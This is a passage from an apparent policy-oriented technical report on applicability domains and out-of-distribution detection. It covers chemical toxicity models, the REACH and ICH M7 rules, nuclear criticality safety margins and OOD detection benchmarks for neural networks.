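Several models can make similar predictions for an input that resembles nothing in their training data. The earlier example fitted a straight line to training values from 1 to 10. If a random forest, which averages many decision trees, replaces the line, each tree splits the values at points between 1 and 10 and so makes the same prediction for every value above 10. The trees' predictions therefore vary exactly as much at 11 as at 1,100, although any distance score would separate the two values.

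Models may disagree about a chemical even when it is well within the training data, because it is close to the decision boundary between toxic and harmless. *PROFIS*, a 2025 method for designing new drug candidates, separates "novelty detection", which concerns distance from the training data, from "confidence estimation", which concerns distance from the decision boundary. Noise in the original experiments also contributes to disagreement. Among compounds with at least three Ames test results, repeated tests agreed 97% of the time for the 150 compounds with the most reliable predictions and 91% of the time for the 150 with the least reliable.

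Chemists use "applicability domain" both for scores based on distance from the training data and for scores based on a model's predicted uncertainty. For example, *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) defines its domain by a variance that the model predicts, without measuring distance from the training data. This variance tracked the actual errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A law that adopted the chemists' term without defining it would allow either kind of score.

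Sushko found that a disagreement score from one set of models also ranked the errors of other models trained on the same compounds, which suggests that disagreement partly reflects gaps in the training set. One neural-network model had an estimated accuracy of at least 90% for about 30% of the compounds in a list of high-volume industrial chemicals, but for only 4% of those in a more diverse commercial catalogue.

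If a regulator mainly wants to catch errors, the Ames results favour using disagreement between models. But a rule meant to protect people about whom the model has little evidence, like the 75-year-old loan applicant, needs a distance measure, because ten models trained on the same 10,000 borrowers may give her the same unsupported answer. Distance can also be calculated before a model is trained. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) uses distances between molecules to suggest in advance where a model will perform poorly, although it found them only modestly useful for this.

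### Setting the limit from held-out errors

The limits described so far are conventions. Researchers in environmental mapping and in materials science have tried to derive limits from a model's measured errors instead. Both groups use cross-validation, which divides the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, deal with models that predict something like soil quality across a continent from measurements at a limited number of sites. Their dissimilarity index is a nearest-neighbour score in which the more important variables count for more. They divide each variable by its standard deviation, multiply it by its importance in the model, and compute

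DI = d/d̄

where d is the distance from the new location to the nearest training point and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means that the location has the same conditions as a training site. At 1, it is as far from its nearest training point as two training points are from each other on average.

The index is computed for each training point as if it were new, using only distances to points in other folds. The limit is the value that 95% of the training points do not exceed. Points within the limit fall inside the "area of applicability", where the cross-validated error should hold on average because validation covered similar distances.

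They chose the 95% figure by testing several alternatives on 972 simulated prediction tasks across Europe, for which they knew every true value. In one task, with 50 training sites and a response between 0 and 1, the cross-validated error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the trees of a random forest showed a quite different pattern from the errors.

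This is the opposite of the Ames result, probably because the data differ. In the simulations, the climate variables fully determined the response, so gaps in the training data's coverage were the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the variables explain less of the outcome. Chemical data contain activity cliffs and noisy measurements, which cause errors even close to the training data. Loan repayment is probably closer to the chemical case, because it depends on illness, job loss and much else that a bank does not record.

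The limit also depends on how the developer divides the data. With the training values 1 to 10 and each value as its own fold, every value is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, and the area extends to 11. With two folds, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, the largest distance from a value to its nearest neighbour in the other fold is 5, and the area extends to 15. The error estimate usually rises too, because the model must predict each half from the other. Meyer and Pebesma saw this with 500 clustered training points. When they kept clusters together in the same fold, the area grew and the cross-validated error rose from 0.021 to 0.039. Both estimates were close to the true errors inside their areas, 0.024 and 0.043. A regulator should therefore require a company to report the limit and the error together, since a wide area may only mean that the company accepts larger errors.

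The recommended limit has changed. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing such maps, reports that the version Meyer and Pebesma published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the limit, so that users can distinguish a location near one isolated site from a location near dozens.

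Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, use density to set domains for models that predict the properties of materials. Their score is

d = 1 − f(x)/f_max

where f(x) is the density of the training data at x and f_max is the highest density at any training point. A score of 0 means the most crowded region. Their hills have a finite width, so d reaches exactly 1 where no training point is near enough to contribute.

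They then hold out whole clusters of similar materials and record the model's error on each. A prediction counts as in-domain if it beats a naive model that always predicts the average. They choose the cutoff on d that best reproduces these labels, measured by the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted predictions that are in-domain, with recall, the share of in-domain predictions that the cutoff accepts.

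Errors generally rose with d. When Schultz and colleagues grouped predictions by d, the cutoff perfectly separated good groups from bad ones in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, though they warn that the grouping and the choice of cutoff may make this result look better than it is. For single predictions, F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of 20 combinations, but this overstates how well the cutoff worked. In seven of the 20, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the overall share of in-domain predictions, so the cutoff accepted practically everything. One random forest beat the naive model on 74% of predictions, so accepting all of them was enough for an F1 of 0.85.

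A stricter cutoff also rejects more materials that are similar to the training data. For a dataset on diffusion, the cutoff with the best F1 accepted 80% of the materials that the researchers considered chemically similar to the training data, but only 64% of all accepted materials were similar. A cutoff strict enough to raise that 64% to 95% accepted only 20% of the similar materials. A regulator can use held-out errors to measure this trade-off, but would still have to decide how many good predictions are worth rejecting to avoid a bad one.

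The method is already in use for individual predictions. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes online models that predict 33 properties and label every new prediction as in-domain or out-of-domain. A decision-level tier would need much the same software.

### Thresholds in recent chemical work

Conventional limits remain common in chemistry. *PGFS++* (2026), a method for improving candidate drugs, accepts a compound if its distance from the training data is at most the training average plus 1.5 standard deviations. This rule puts about 46 of the 775 training compounds outside the model's domain.

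Small changes to a limit can reclassify thousands of cases. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) used a model to screen computer-generated molecules for new scents, and 18,992 had a predicted probability of success above 99%. With a similarity limit of 0.2465, derived from the training data, 93.0% of these molecules were inside the domain. The share fell to 68.5% at a limit of 0.35 and to 55.7% at 0.40. In *AmesNet*, a 2026 model for the Ames test, 51% of the compounds in one test set had a Tanimoto similarity to the training data below 0.50, and 78% were below 0.65.

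Similarity predicts performance on average. *ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the training set and measured how often its models ranked a toxic molecule above a harmless one. The average across many kinds of toxicity was 0.77 for the least similar group and 0.86 for the most similar, where 0.5 is chance. For one hormone-receptor test, the figure rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for the Ames test it barely changed. A similarity cutoff that works for one kind of toxicity may therefore be useless for another, even with the same molecules and descriptors.

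A chemical inside the domain is also not necessarily safe. In the scent study, 81.1% of the molecules that a separate check flagged as chemically reactive were inside the domain. The model could reliably predict how a molecule smells without providing any information about whether it is safe to inhale.

A distance score also doesn't show why a region has little data. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) still considers domain analysis essential for predicting drug safety, alongside alternatives such as conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to produce sets of possible answers with a guaranteed average error rate. But it describes two compounds with similar distances and uncertainty scores, one from a region that chemists have barely explored and the other from a region they have repeatedly abandoned after signs of harm. The bank's files may likewise contain few borrowers of a certain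 kind because such people rarely applied, or because loan officers had good reason to turn them down. A distance score would put both kinds of applicant in the same tier.

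## Chemical, drug and nuclear rules that use a domain test

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and nuclear materials already attach consequences to using a model outside its domain. Under EU chemicals law, a prediction for a chemical outside the domain cannot replace a laboratory test. Drug regulators require a further assessment before they accept such a prediction, and US nuclear guidance increases the safety margin. Data on the drug rule also show how much the domain test matters in practice.

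### A condition for skipping a laboratory test

Companies that register a chemical under REACH must supply data on its hazards, often from animal tests. Section 1.3 of the law's Annex XI, available in REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, lets them use a QSAR prediction instead of a test on four conditions:

- the model has established scientific validity
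- the chemical falls within the model's applicability domain
- the result is adequate for classifying and labelling the chemical or for assessing its risks
- the company provides adequate and reliable documentation of the method.

A prediction must meet all four conditions, so even a well-validated model cannot replace a test for a chemical outside its domain. The company must then do the test or find another kind of legally accepted evidence. But section 1.3 does not specify how to draw the domain and contains no score or threshold, so in practice the model's developer chooses both the score and the threshold.

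The OECD's five validation principles do not prescribe a method either, but they oblige developers to explain theirs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) sets out what the principles mean for models that predict the Ames test:

| Principle | Meaning for a model of the Ames test |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | The training data come from the standard OECD version of the test |
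| Unambiguous algorithm | The developer discloses the algorithm, and whether it learned from data or applies rules written by experts |
| Defined domain of applicability | The developer explains how to calculate the domain, and users get a warning when the model has too little information for a reliable prediction |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictive power | The developer tests the model on data it was not trained on and shows that it is not overfitted |
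| Mechanistic interpretation | There is enough information to judge whether the model's features make chemical sense |

These principles apply to models. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, whose second edition appeared in 2024, adds criteria for single predictions. An assessor checks that the input was correct, that the chemical is in the domain, that the prediction is reliable and that it suits the regulatory purpose. The assessor checks domain and reliability separately, so a chemical can be in the domain and still have an unreliable prediction.

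The company is the first to decide whether its chemical is in the domain. A practical guide from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, treats this as a separate step, which comes after checking that the model is valid. ECHA may examine any registration, but it does not automatically check every claim about a domain. When it added new fields for QSAR predictions to its registration software, ECHA told companies that its completeness check would not cover these fields for now. It might later make the domain field mandatory, but that field is only a list of options. ECHA also said that one valid prediction can be enough, so a company does not have to report predictions from every available model.

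Appeal decisions that depend on the domain condition are hard to find. The nearest is probably *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2018), in a case brought by the Danish company Cheminova. Cheminova wanted to avoid animal tests on one chemical by using the results of tests on a similar one, a method called read-across, and offered QSAR results in support. The Board did not have to decide whether the chemical was in the model's domain, because Cheminova confirmed at the hearing that it was not relying on section 1.3.

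REACH describes read-across as prediction "by interpolation to other substances in the group", using "interpolation" in a looser sense that doesn't involve a convex hull. ECHA accepted that Cheminova's two chemicals had similar structures, but the law also requires that their toxic effects are likely to be similar, and there were no test data to compare. The Board held that the QSAR results could support the argument but could not replace the missing data. It also put the burden of proof for read-across on the company, since ECHA's task is to examine the argument, not to improve it.

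### How ICH M7 sorts drug impurities

ICH M7 is a guideline on drug impurities that could cause cancer by damaging DNA. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, issued it in 2014.

For each impurity, a company first looks for existing test data. If there are none, it runs two kinds of QSAR model: one that applies expert-written rules about structures known to react with DNA, and a statistical one trained on past Ames results. If both give a clear negative, the impurity counts as non-mutagenic. If either raises an alert, the impurity counts as a possible mutagen unless an expert review finds a valid reason to overrule the alert.

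Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, list the guideline's five classes. With their main consequences, they are:

| Class | Impurity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known to cause both mutations and cancer | Limit specific to the chemical or its group |
| 2 | Known mutagen, effect on cancer unknown | General intake limit |
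| 3 | Alert unrelated to the drug's own structure, no test data | Ames test or general intake limit |
| 4 | Same alert as the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Counts as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | No alert, or enough data to dismiss it | Counts as non-mutagenic |

The general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that patients take for more than ten years. These classes are effectively risk tiers, and a model's prediction can be enough to place an impurity in one. An Ames test result takes precedence over the prediction, so an impurity that tests negative goes into class 5 even if a model flagged it.

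The guideline also considers the dose. Two negative predictions are enough for an impurity if patients take up to 1 milligram of it a day. For long-term use above that amount, the European Medicines Agency says companies could consider a minimum set of laboratory tests even if both predictions are negative.

### What an out-of-domain result triggers

ICH M7 has no separate class for impurities outside a model's domain. If one of the two models gives an out-of-domain result, the company must do an additional assessment before it can put the impurity in class 5. The European Medicines Agency accepts one or more of the following:

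- a comparison with similar chemicals that have Ames results
- an expert's examination of whether the structure could react with DNA
- a prediction from another validated model of the same kind that has the impurity in its domain.

If none of this gives enough support, Amberg and colleagues recommend an Ames test, or treating the impurity as class 3 and limiting its amount. An out-of-domain result therefore blocks the lenient class without automatically putting the impurity in a strict one. The European Medicines Agency justifies this on the grounds that chemists understand well which structures react with DNA, so the models are unlikely to fail to recognise a dangerous structure.

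Amberg and colleagues describe two cases in which the assessment reached different conclusions. One impurity contained a fragment that was absent from the statistical model's training data. But it differed from the drug only by an added hydroxyl group, which does not react with DNA, and the drug had tested negative, so reviewers put the impurity in class 5. Another impurity raised no alert in the expert rules and was out of domain for the statistical model. A second statistical model gave an unclear result and pointed to a group of atoms called an oxime. The most similar chemicals with that group were mutagens, so reviewers put the impurity in class 3. The domain test had led them to a hazard that the expert rules missed.

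A company can also bring an impurity into the domain by adding related chemicals, such as the drug itself, to the model's training data. This resembles adding one 80-year-old borrower to the bank's files, except that the added chemical comes with a test result that bears directly on the impurity, and that the company may have to document the change and show that the new model still follows the OECD principles. Letting a company switch to another model is easier to abuse, in the same way as letting it choose freely among domain tests.

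Out-of-domain results are common. In an analysis that Amberg and colleagues cite, 18% of the impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had one. Companies resolved them as follows:

| Response | Share of out-of-domain impurities |
|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 70% |
| Testing the impurity or controlling its amount | 21% |
| Another model | 6% |
| No follow-up | 3% |

About a fifth of these impurities led to a laboratory test or a limit, and most of the rest needed only an expert's time.

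Expert review seems to clear more impurities than it flags. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017. Some had indeterminate predictions because the models had relevant data but the data conflicted. Reviewers changed 61% of these predictions to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% as they were. These figures do not show how often later tests proved the reviewers right.

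### How often out-of-domain chemicals were mutagens

Amberg and colleagues also measured how much an out-of-domain result matters. Drug companies ran both kinds of model on 15,886 of their own chemicals with known Ames results, most of which had not been in the models' training data. Of these chemicals, 17.25% were mutagens, and about a quarter were outside the domain of at least one model.

The effect of the domain is clearest among chemicals for which the expert rules gave a clear negative, because only the statistical model's result then varies:

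| Statistical model's result | Chemicals | Mutagens |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, in domain | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Indeterminate | 668 | 23.2% |
| Positive | 353 | 24.7% |

If companies had accepted the expert rules' negative result whenever the statistical model was out of domain, they would have passed 118 mutagens per 1,000 chemicals, compared with 81 when both models were negative and in domain. That is almost half as many again, but still far fewer than when the statistical model was indeterminate, so conflicting evidence about a chemical was a stronger warning than too little evidence.

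Being out of domain was not in itself a sign of danger. About 14% of the chemicals with at least one out-of-domain result were mutagens, compared with 17.25% of the whole collection. The share was 11.8% both for chemicals outside the domain of both models and for those outside only the statistical model's domain. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of the out-of-domain chemicals resemble new drugs that lack reactive groups.

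The domain test also left most of the missed mutagens unflagged. The 7,978 chemicals that both models cleared in domain included about 650 mutagens, and the 2,027 out-of-domain ones included about 240. Even if companies had tested all 2,027 in the laboratory, they would still have missed the roughly 650 mutagens that were in domain.

For most of the 2,027 out-of-domain chemicals, the statistical model still calculated a useful probability that the chemical was a mutagen. Of the 1,415 chemicals with a probability below 0.2, 8.8% were mutagens, close to the rate for chemicals with two clear negative results. Of the 339 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, 17.1% were. Amberg and colleagues suggest that a quick expert review may be enough for the group below 0.2. The usefulness of these probabilities is consistent with the earlier Ames comparison, in which scores based on predictions were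 better at identifying likely errors than scores based on distance. A rule that discarded every out-of-domain prediction would lose the information in these probabilities.

The figures have some weaknesses. The chemicals are confidential, so nobody could check the combined data for duplicates, and Amberg and colleagues had to fit results from different software into common categories. Companies also tended to test impurities after a model had raised an alert, which may have biased the shares of mutagens.

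### A safety margin that grows outside the data

Nuclear safety guidance does more than classify a case as inside or outside a domain. People who handle or store enriched uranium or plutonium have to prevent accidental chain reactions, so engineers calculate the multiplication factor k, which is roughly the number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1, when the material is called critical.

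Engineers check their software against reference data from laboratory experiments in which k was almost exactly 1. The range of materials, shapes and neutron energies that these experiments cover is the "area of applicability". The US standard for such checks is the American Nuclear Society's *Validation of Neutron Transport Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculations* (2017), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses with some exceptions. The NRC also publishes guidance written by contractors, but this is not binding, unlike the NRC's regulations and licences.

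The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology*, published in 2001, gives a formula for the highest calculated k that counts as safe:

limit = 1 + b − u − m − a

Here b is the software's average error in the experiments, set to zero if the software overestimates k, and u allows for the uncertainty in that error. The general safety margin m must be at least 0.02. The last term, a, is an extra margin for a system outside the area of applicability, and is zero for a system inside it. A design passes if its calculated k, plus twice the statistical uncertainty of the calculation, is below the limit.

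In the guide's worked example, 25 experiments give a value of about 0.976 after accounting for b and u. The general margin of 0.02 lowers the limit to 0.956, and the extra margin of 0.03 for systems outside the area of applicability lowers it to 0.926. A storage rack that scores 0.94 would therefore pass only if it is inside the area of applicability.

To set the extra margin, engineers vary only the unfamiliar feature in their calculations and then apply judgement. The guide classes a parameter 5% to 10% beyond the experiments as a large extrapolation. Above 10%, it generally calls for new experiments, or a detailed technical justification if no suitable experiments exist. The requirements therefore increase in steps, from no extra margin to a larger margin to new data.

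The margin can also grow continuously. The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared in 2025, includes a method that calculates the uncertainty at a parameter value x as

u(x) = t × S × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/D)

where n is the number of experiments, x̄ is their average parameter value and D is the sum of their squared deviations from it. S measures how widely the results scatter around a trend line, and t sets the level of confidence. The last two terms under the root are the leverage h from the straight-line example in chemistry. Chemists compare h with a cutoff, but here a higher h simply makes the limit stricter. The formula covers only statistical uncertainty. It cannot detect errors in the underlying nuclear data under conditions that no experiment has tested.

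### Similar parameters can hide different physics

Experts have agreed on tolerances for each parameter in the area of applicability. For example, if a system has 90% uranium-235, the experiments may have between 80% and 100% uranium-235. But a system can be within the range of every parameter an engineer checks and still behave differently from the experiments.

The NRC's 2025 report gives the example of highly enriched uranium dissolved in heavy water. Its typical neutron energy lay between those of two groups of experiments, one with uranium metal and the other with uranium in ordinary water, so a prediction for it looked like interpolation. A trend line through both groups predicted that the software would underestimate k by about 0.002, but the actual underestimate was about 0.013. The difference of about 0.010 would use up half of the minimum safety margin.

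The similarity index c_k avoids some of this problem. It measures how strongly the same uncertainties in nuclear data would affect both systems, so it compares their likely causes of error instead of their outward features. The highest possible value is 1. Oak Ridge has treated experiments above 0.9 as similar to the system and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginally similar. The NRC has described values above 0.95 as "a very high degree of similarity", but the report recommends judging acceptable values case by case.

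The index depends on estimates of how uncertain the nuclear data are, and these estimates change. Early assessments found that a few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel scored above 0.8 when compared with spent reactor fuel. With a later version of the software and its data, none scored that high in the case examined. Newer estimates then made some of them applicable again, though the experiments had not changed. A company whose legal tier depended on such an index could change tiers because someone had updated a database.

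The report also closes the loophole that the 80-year-old borrower opened in the loan rule. If a material is missing from the experiments, adding a few that contain it is generally not enough, because the many others have far more effect on the average error. Including too many dissimilar experiments is dangerous for the same reason. The software underestimated k by 0.0038 on average for uranium solutions, but by only 0.0013 when the solutions were pooled with metals. Using the larger, pooled set would therefore have made the limit for solutions less strict.

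If no suitable experiments exist, engineers can remove the untested material from the calculation, as long as this raises k and the design still passes. They can also estimate how large an error the gap could cause and add a margin to cover it. The NRC's *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* applies similarity indices and these margins to two kinds of shipping package and a storage cask for spent fuel.

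### Why regulators can apply these tests

The drug and nuclear rules each concern one measurable quantity. ICH M7 covers only chemicals that react with DNA, not those that cause cancer in other ways. The nuclear limit applies only to k. Domain tests are harder to use for broader questions. In the Cheminova case, ECHA argued that QSAR results could not establish that two chemicals had similar effects in complex areas such as the development of unborn animals.

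Regulators can also reproduce the results. In 2016 the FDA's specialists in computational toxicology received 217 requests for advice on ICH M7 submissions, covering 473 chemicals. They can search for test data themselves and rerun the predictions with software from three suppliers. For nuclear calculations, an international handbook describes peer-reviewed experiments, and the NRC's 2001 guide requires each validation report to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

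After a failed domain test, a company can still run an Ames test, limit the impurity, commission new experiments or accept a larger safety margin. A regulator can therefore tolerate many false alarms, since none has to end in a ban. A bank has no equivalent of the Ames test, because the only way to find out whether a 75-year-old would repay a loan is to lend to her.

Finally, the experts who review flagged cases have knowledge from outside the model. The chemist who cleared the impurity with the extra hydroxyl group knew how that group behaves and had a test result for the drug itself. Without such knowledge, a reviewer could do little more than accept or reject the prediction on instinct.

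## Out-of-distribution detection for neural networks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods flag inputs that are unlikely to come from the training distribution. Chemists can describe a molecule with a modest number of meaningful descriptors, but photographs are harder to describe. A typical image classifier receives about 150,000 pixel values, and two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly all of them. As it processes an image, however, the classifier computes a more useful representation, which most OOD detection methods reuse.

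### From an input to a novelty score

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an input x into a list of activations, φ(x). The output layer turns these into one number per class, called a logit and written ℓ₁ to ℓ_C for C classes. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(ℓ_c) / (e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_C))

In each of the following formulas a higher score means a more novel input, and the detector raises an alarm if s(x) > t.

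Maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats an input as novel if no class is a clear favourite:

s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c

The energy score also uses the overall size of the logits:

s(x) = −log(e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_C))

Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks. One photograph produces the logits 8, 2 and 1, and another produces 3, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the network assigns both photographs a 99.7% probability of being cats, and their MSP scores are the same. Their energy scores are −8 and −3, so the second photograph looks more novel by that measure.

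Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations are from the centre of the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the activations for class c in the training data, and Σ describes their spread and correlations. The score resembles the chemists' leverage, but it has a separate centre for each class.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, x₍ₖ₎:

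s(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖

A generative model needs no classes. It learns how probable each possible input is under the training distribution, and the score is the negative log-likelihood:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Only the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure distance from training data. The MSP and energy scores, like the disagreement scores in chemistry, depend on a model's predictions. The terms "OOD detection" and "applicability domain" therefore both cover more than distance scores.

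### Two measures of success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about how a detector would work in practice.

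FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold t lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. It is the percentage of novel inputs that also pass, so lower is better.

The definition of FPR95 above depends on which inputs count as "positive". *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, counts familiar inputs as positive, which gives that definition. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts novel inputs as positive. Taken literally, that would make FPR95 the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Regulators who set a legal limit on FPR95 would therefore have to specify which definition they mean.

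### Near and far novelty

OpenOOD v1.5 divides novel images into near and far groups. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the near group shows other kinds of object and the far group includes digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROC percentages for the four classifier-based scores and for ASH, which simplifies the activations before computing an energy-style score:

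| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Every detector does worse on near novelty than on far novelty. ASH is the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet, while the nearest-neighbour score ranks first on CIFAR-10 but fourth on near novelty for ImageNet.

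For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues classed novel datasets as "near" based on how difficult they were for detectors, not on a measured distance. They did this because they found it hard to group a thousand varied classes by meaning. The gap between the two ImageNet columns is therefore partly a result of how they chose the groups.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many novel images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 38% for the energy score on the same far ImageNet groups. Despite its AUROC of 89.5%, the energy score accepted 38% of the novel images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

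More recent networks do better on the older tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. The lowest FPR95 was 1.2% for plant photographs, 16.9% for NINCO, a hand-checked set in OpenOOD's near group, and 21.2% for Textures, which is in the far group. The same detector did best on NINCO and Textures, so for this network the "near" images were easier to detect than the "far" ones. However, some Textures images may show ImageNet objects, which would inflate the Textures figure.

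Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from 655 mislabeled ImageNet images that belong to none of the dataset's thousand classes, such as a photo of a Denison barb, a fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The best detector for EVA02-L missed 65% of them. All these figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of the 21 detectors for each test set after seeing the results. A company installing a detector would have to choose one before knowing what novel inputs would arrive.

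### Rankings that do not carry over

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. They varied which of 17 datasets counted as familiar. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% for at least one of these datasets.

Their explanation, similar to the cat example, is that some scores depend on how far the best class stands out from the others, and some on how well it matches in absolute terms. When the familiar data were photographs of bird species, a version of MSP mistook 23% of novel images for familiar ones, while the largest logit alone mistook only 2%. On ImageNet, the version of MSP made fewer of these errors than the largest logit.

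Detectors can do worse than chance on medical images. In *SABRE* (2026), the energy score had an AUROC of 98.5% on a standard set of nature photographs but 43.6% on tissue images, and MSP fell from 87.9% to 29.9%. A detector with an AUROC below 50% tends to rate familiar inputs as more novel than novel ones. Mahalanobis distance, the weakest of the five on ImageNet, still worked on the tissue images.

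Detectors also perform poorly for models that predict the properties of materials. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings, and every detector not trained on labelled novel examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance.

Fitting a detector to examples of novel data can make it look much better than it is. Researchers usually fit it on some images from a novel dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead tested it on a novel dataset not used for fitting. For a simple linear detector fitted to ImageNet activations, AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7%. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by a score that used no novel examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause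 this problem.

A company that knew which datasets a regulator would use could therefore pass the test without being able to detect much else.

### When novel inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common novel inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. If a share π of inputs is novel, and the detector flags a share d of the novel inputs and a share a of the familiar ones, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

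In the earlier loan example, the bank received 20,000 applications a year, 1% of them from people over 70. Suppose those 200 applications are novel and the other 19,800 are familiar. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of novel ones gives these results:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 160 | 40 |
| Familiar | 990 | 18,810 |

Only 160 of the 1,150 alarms, about 14%, are correct, and the detector misses 40 of the 200 novel applications. This 80% detection rate corresponds to an FPR95 of 20%, which is better than the energy score's 38% on far ImageNet novelty. With the 65% FPR95 from the hardest ImageNet test, the detector would catch 70 of the 200, and only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

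If the bank sold its model to a lender abroad and half the applicants there were novel, 94% of alarms would be correct with the same detector and threshold. A legal rule that treated every alarm alike would therefore burden the two lenders very differently. At the bank, loan officers would review seven flagged files for every one that was novel.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more novel applicants. Conformal methods, the subject of the next section, can control the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm, here 5%, but not the share of novel inputs that the detector catches.

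### Why likelihood can point the wrong way

Generative models can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, although they seem to offer the most direct test because they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify the training data or inputs like it.

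*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 16.5% for a model trained on small pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. This is far below the 50% expected by chance, and means the model usually rated a digit as more familiar than a piece of clothing.

Such failures can occur partly because likelihood measures density at a point, and the densest point need not be typical. Suppose each familiar input consists of 1,000 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The densest point is the one where every number is 0, but a typical input lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from that point, and practically none come near it. An input of 1,000 zeros would therefore have the highest likelihood despite being extraordinary.

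Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that the likelihood leaves out half of the comparison. Whether x is novel depends on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. The likelihood also changes if someone encodes the same input differently, as the distance to the hull changed with the units for creatinine, whereas this ratio does not.

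Defenders of generative models have found corrected scores, several of which raised the AUROC for digits above 90% in the clothing experiment. One had an AUROC of at least 96% on all eight novel datasets. Another correction fixed most of the problem with digits but cut the AUROC for house numbers from 99.8% to 54.6%, so a correction needs testing on more than the case that prompted it.

### What theory rules out

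Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about what is novel. For example, a new branch of the bank might attract only applicants whom the detector scores as most familiar, in the lower half of the usual range of scores. These applicants come from a different distribution, but the AUROC for telling them from ordinary applicants would be only 25%. Someone can construct such a population for any detector.

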